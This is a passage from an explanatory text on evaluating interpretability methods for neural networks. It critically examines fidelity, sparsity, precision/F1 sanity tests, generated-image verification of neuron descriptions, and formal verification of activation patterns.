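$$\mathrm{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[\hat{y}(g_i \setminus m_i) \neq \hat{y}(g_i)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{Infidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[\hat{y}(m_i) \neq \hat{y}(g_i)\bigr]$$

$$\mathrm{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(1 - \frac{|m_i|}{|g_i|}\right)$$

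A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. High fidelity means removing the mask often changes the network's decision, low infidelity means keeping only the mask rarely changes it, and a sparsity near 1 means the mask is small. A second version of fidelity and infidelity measures the fall in the probability of the original class instead of counting changed decisions. If the network gives a molecule a 0.9 probability of being mutagenic, and this falls to 0.3 without the mask and 0.7 with only the mask, the molecule adds 0.6 to the fidelity sum and 0.2 to the infidelity sum.

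Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compared INSIDE-GNN with four other methods, including GNNExplainer, which learns a separate mask for each graph. They report that INSIDE-GNN beat the best competitor by an average of 231% on the probability version of fidelity and 207% on the version that counts decisions. These percentages seem to be ratios of the two scores rather than increases. In the published scores, INSIDE-GNN's best result on each dataset is on average 2.2 to 2.3 times the best competitor's, an increase of about 125% to 130%.

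The table gives the scores based on decisions, using the simplest INSIDE-GNN mask.

| Dataset | Fidelity: INSIDE-GNN | Fidelity: best competitor | Infidelity: INSIDE-GNN | Infidelity: GNNExplainer | Sparsity: INSIDE-GNN | Sparsity: GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Proteins | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| BA2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.002 | 0.62 |
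| Aids | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| BBBP | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Mutagen | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

INSIDE-GNN has higher fidelity on five datasets, but GNNExplainer has lower infidelity on four. Each method does well on the measure it optimises. GNNExplainer looks for a mask that preserves the prediction, while Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues chose the mask with the highest fidelity from all those the rules produced. Choosing the best of many masks raises the score even if none of them is meaningful. If a graph had 20 masks and removing each had an independent 10% chance of changing the decision, at least one removal would change it 88% of the time.

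GNNExplainer's masks contain about half of each graph, which makes it easier to preserve the decision. Mask size is only part of the explanation, because GNNExplainer's masks of ten edges change only 5% of the decisions on the Aids dataset, compared with 81% for INSIDE-GNN's masks. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest that a mask built from a single rule is not enough for a complex dataset and that several rules should be combined.

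The perfect infidelity on BA2 means very little, because the masks contain more than 99% of each graph and the network receives almost the whole graph. The fidelity of 0.49 is no more informative. Removing the mask changed the decision for every graph classed as a house and for none classed as a ring, so the network outputs "ring" when almost nothing is left, and the fidelity equals the share of graphs classed as houses.

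### What a changed decision can mean

Fidelity assumes that removing the important part of a graph will reverse the decision. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues point out that this is not always possible. Deleting edges cannot turn a ring into a house, because a house needs a triangle, and it is hard to make a harmless molecule toxic by removing atoms. A good explanation can therefore have low fidelity for such classes.

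The network's classifications don't always follow this logic. Removing only five edges from each BA2 graph made the network classify 84% of the rings as houses. In Mutagen, removing the simplest masks turned 89% of the molecules classed as harmless into "mutagenic" ones, and 80% of those classed as mutagenic into "harmless" ones. The change from harmless to mutagenic was supposed to be the harder one, but it happened more often. A molecule with pieces missing is unlike anything in the training data, so some of these changes may be reactions to the damage and give little evidence of how important the missing piece was.

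These scores may be useful for testing the units, but they do not test the translation. The mask comes from the nodes where the units are active and does not depend on the descriptions. Swapping the descriptions of two rules would leave every score in the table unchanged.

### Does the description fit the pattern?

To test the fit, one can treat the description as a prediction of where the pattern holds. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that also match the pattern. Recall is the share of inputs matching the pattern that also fit the description. (Some papers treat the pattern as the prediction, which swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged.)

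The table shows an invented pattern in a molecule network, which someone has described as "nitrogen atom".

| Atoms | Number | Nitrogen atoms among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern holds, 20 strongest activations | 20 | 19 |
| Pattern holds, weaker activations | 80 | 31 |
| Pattern does not hold | 900 | 150 |

Someone who looked only at the 20 strongest activations would find that 19 are nitrogen and probably accept the description. Over all 1,000 atoms, 200 are nitrogen and the pattern holds at 50 of them, so precision is 50/200, or 0.25. The pattern holds at 100 atoms, so recall is 50/100, or 0.5. Then

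$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 50}{100 + 200} \approx 0.33$$

Adding a few random atoms for contrast hides the problem, as it did for the letter "b" in Gemma-2-2B. F1 would be about 0.9 on the 20 strongest activations and 20 atoms where the pattern does not hold.

### Searching until something fits

A search through many candidate descriptions will find some that fit by accident. If a description has an independent one-half chance of fitting each of ten inputs, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting all ten. A search through 10,000 such descriptions would find about ten worthless ones that fit every input.

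Activation rules can fit their training data perfectly and still be much less precise on new data. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) present a tool that trains a decision tree on a layer's activations and reads each path through the tree as a rule. They applied it to CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to find rules for when it classifies pictures of cars and trucks correctly. They had only 497 pictures, each with 263,168 activations. A rule for correct answers and a rule for mistakes both had 100% precision on the training pictures, but only 67% and 36% respectively on the test pictures.

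The precision and recall reported for these rules imply that the test set contained 100 correctly classified pictures and 49 mistakes. Picking pictures at random would therefore give a precision of 67% for correct answers and 33% for mistakes, so the rules hardly did better than chance, although Gopinath and colleagues think they show potential. On handwritten digits, with far more examples and far fewer units, two of the tool's rules kept precisions of 95% and 100% on new images.

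The remedy is to choose a description on one set of inputs and score it on another. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) also recommend this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, and they examine the less obvious problem that many scores cannot distinguish a right description from a wrong one even on the right data.

### Sanity checks for the scores

The simplest example is a unit that is active only for pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

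| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall although it is too broad, and "cat" has perfect precision although it is too narrow. "Pet" scores higher than both only on IoU.

Oikarinen and colleagues propose two tests for the scores used to judge descriptions. Both start from a correct description and a list of the inputs it fits. The missing labels test removes each input from the list with a probability of one half, which makes the description too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which makes the description too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. They tried 18 scores on image and language models and on idealised units, and passed a score only if it fell for more than 90% of units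 in every test.

The table shows how often some of these scores fell for real units.

| Score | Labels missing | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fails |
| Correlation, on top-activating and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
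| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |

Only five scores passed: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. In a very common test, people judge whether a unit's top-activating images fit its description. This measures only recall, so it cannot detect a description that is too broad.

Most of the failures come from units that are rarely active. If a unit is active on one input in 10,000, a description that fits all of those inputs and an equal number of others is correct for 99.99% of inputs, so its accuracy is almost the same as a perfect description's. Its F1 is 0.67 rather than 1, because F1 leaves out the inputs that neither fit the description nor activate the unit.

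Oikarinen and colleagues did not test weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc), the score that INSIDE-GNN uses for descriptions, but the result for WRAcc follows from its formula. For a given pattern, WRAcc depends only on the share of supporting nodes that fit the description minus the share of other nodes that fit it. The same is true of balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supporting nodes and on other nodes. The two scores therefore rank descriptions in the same order, and WRAcc, like balanced accuracy, scores broad descriptions of rare patterns too highly. This is why the description for the floor of the house could have many wrong matches despite its score of 0.24.

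Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also used units whose correct description they knew, such as the output unit for a class, to measure how well each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while F1 and IoU reached 0.81 and recall reached 0.67. They suggest that F1 and IoU do worse than correlation because both reduce activations to zeros and ones.

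### Does the property trigger the units?

A description can fit the data well and still be wrong about the cause, as with the polar bears and the temperature in May. To find the cause, one has to change the described property and keep everything else the same.

The house description fails this test, because a graph convolutional layer cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six nodes. We can show this with two copies of a BA2 graph that contains a house. If we delete the edge between the roof peak and the left wall top in each copy, then join each peak to the left wall top of the other copy, the two roof triangles become one ring of six nodes. The floor corners no longer touch a triangle, but every node keeps the same number and kind of neighbours, so the floor corners still activate all six units if they did before. Touching one triangle therefore does not trigger the units,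 although it describes where the pattern holds in BA2.

Photographs have no such formula, so researchers make new inputs and measure the response. DISCERN does this for graphs by running each proposed graph through the network, and Concept Induction does it for images with pictures from a web search. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use a text-to-image model. Their method has three steps:

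1. **Select.** They keep a unit only if its 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times its median, and collect its 20 most activating images. Units that respond to everything about equally drop out.
2. **Hypothesize.** They crop each image to the region that activates the unit most, group similar crops, and use a model trained on images and text to find the two best-matching phrases for each group.
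3. **Verify.** They generate new images from each phrase and count how many activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original images did. This share is the activation rate.

For one unit, the method proposed the descriptions "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Their activation rates were 0.26 and 0.98, respectively, so the researchers rejected "small round beards", although it had seemed plausible from the top-activating images.

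Across units in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, the method's average activation rate was 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, the best competitor. Ji and colleagues describe this as about 1.5 times the competitor's rate, but the method's verification step discards every phrase whose rate is below the average, and the reported figure averages only the rest. If four phrases had rates of 0.98, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.26, the average would be 0.66 before this step and 0.94 after it. Without the step, the method's rate was 72.87%, which is a fairer comparison with 57.91%. This comparison still somewhat favours the method, because this version also leaves out the units with no clear preference.

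The result also depends on whether the generator can produce the kind of images the network was trained on. For a network trained on satellite images, the average rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a similar network trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures looked quite unlike real satellite images.

A high activation rate has the same weakness as precision. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of poodles will activate it every time, so the description "poodle" will pass despite being too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend combining tests on generated images with a measure of recall on existing ones. A picture generated from "curly dense coat" probably also shows the rest of the dog, so the test cannot show whether the coat or the rest of the dog activates the unit.

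### Changing one thing at a time

More controlled tests edit an existing input. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start with a condition on a hidden unit, such as "this unit is above its threshold", and look for the image region responsible. They accept a region only if removing it makes the condition false. For inputs with labelled attributes, *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) checks whether flipping an attribute changes the truth of a condition on the hidden units.

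These tests link part of the input to the units, but they can leave it unclear how to describe that part. For example, covering a dog's coat removes its colour, its texture and part of the dog's outline at once. Showing the same dog with a straight coat would isolate the curls better.

Researchers can also intervene on the units. Ji and colleagues found that one unit in ResNet-50 responds mainly to cats' eyes, and that switching it off lowers accuracy mostly for cats and their relatives. This is evidence that the unit helps the network label cats correctly, but it does not confirm that the unit responds to eyes, because switching off a unit that responded to whiskers could have had the same effect. Testing that would require changing the eyes in the picture.

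### What a proof about a pattern establishes

All the tests so far use examples, so they could miss an exception. Formal verification is meant to rule out exceptions altogether. A verifier receives a network, a condition on its input and an unwanted output, and searches for an input that satisfies the condition and produces that output. If it proves that no such input exists, the network can never produce that output under that condition. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that an exact answer is possible when the network and the conditions are piecewise linear, as they are with ReLU. The problem is NP-hard in general, so the time needed can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. However, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that verifiers have recently become much more practical.

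Most verification work proves that small changes to one given input do not alter the decision. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that the regions proved in this way were too small to include the images in a test set, and proposed using activation patterns instead. If $R_P$ is the set of all inputs that match pattern $P$, and $F_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, the aim is to prove

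$$F_c(x) > F_k(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in R_P \text{ and every other class } k$$

This is much stronger than an ordinary activation rule. The house pattern would fail because it also holds in 16 graphs that the network does not classify as houses.

A pattern can require some units to be on and others off, and leave the rest free. A pattern with more conditions matches fewer inputs, so a proof is easier to find. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, therefore start with a long pattern that most inputs of a class share. They free one unit at a time, run the verifier, and restore the unit's condition if the proof fails or takes more than five minutes.

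| Network and class | Units in the first pattern | Units left | Test inputs of the class that match: first pattern | Test inputs of the class that match: final pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer data, class 0 | 102 | 31 | 81% | 95% |
| Handwritten digits, digit 0 | 751 | 480 | 72% | 99% |

The shorter patterns cover nearly all the test inputs, including ones that the search never used. The guarantee can be narrower than this coverage suggests, because Geng, Wang and colleagues also accept proofs that hold only for matching inputs close to a given input. They could not verify patterns for VGG-19, a large image network. Even the shortened patterns are far longer than INSIDE-GNN's, and the researchers leave making them readable to future work.

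Gopinath and colleagues also prove some of their rules for inputs within the smallest box containing the supporting examples. They proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but that rule concerns the last layer, whose ten units are the scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202 and every other score except that for 9 to be below 1,779, so the verifier only had to rule out 9. A hidden-layer rule for the digit 2 was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, the tool had proved that matching images within the box would not be classed as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. When a proof fails, the tool shrinks the region, if necessary to a single input, where success is certain. Readers should therefore check which inputs a proof covers.

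In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) use hidden units to make proofs faster. A solver normally has to consider both states of every ReLU unit. They fix some units in the state they have for a chosen input, and for others they guide the solver to try a certain state first. The result is a formula about the inputs, and any input that satisfies it is guaranteed to get the same class as the chosen input. This let them explain deeper networks than earlier logical methods could handle, but the formulas "remain large and complex" and need a separate step to make them readable.

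### Why the proof does not extend to the words

The verifier works with weights, thresholds and class scores, not the description, so a proof about a pattern called "floor of the house" would be just as valid if the pattern had any other name. To extend the guarantee to the description, one would also have to prove that every input that fits the description matches the pattern.

Testing a description against the network requires an exact definition of the description. "Degree is 2" has one, so a program can check it. The sound rules for averaging graph networks go further by stating their conditions as facts about the graph, so the guarantee applies to the readable rule itself. Nobody has a formula for "snowy mountain" in terms of pixels, so for most images people still use examples to link words to units.

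Suppose someone proved that the invented molecule network classes a molecule as mutagenic whenever one of its atoms matches the pattern. The pattern holds at only 50 of the 200 nitrogen atoms, so the proof would not cover a molecule whose nitrogen atoms all fail to match it, even though the description fits that molecule.
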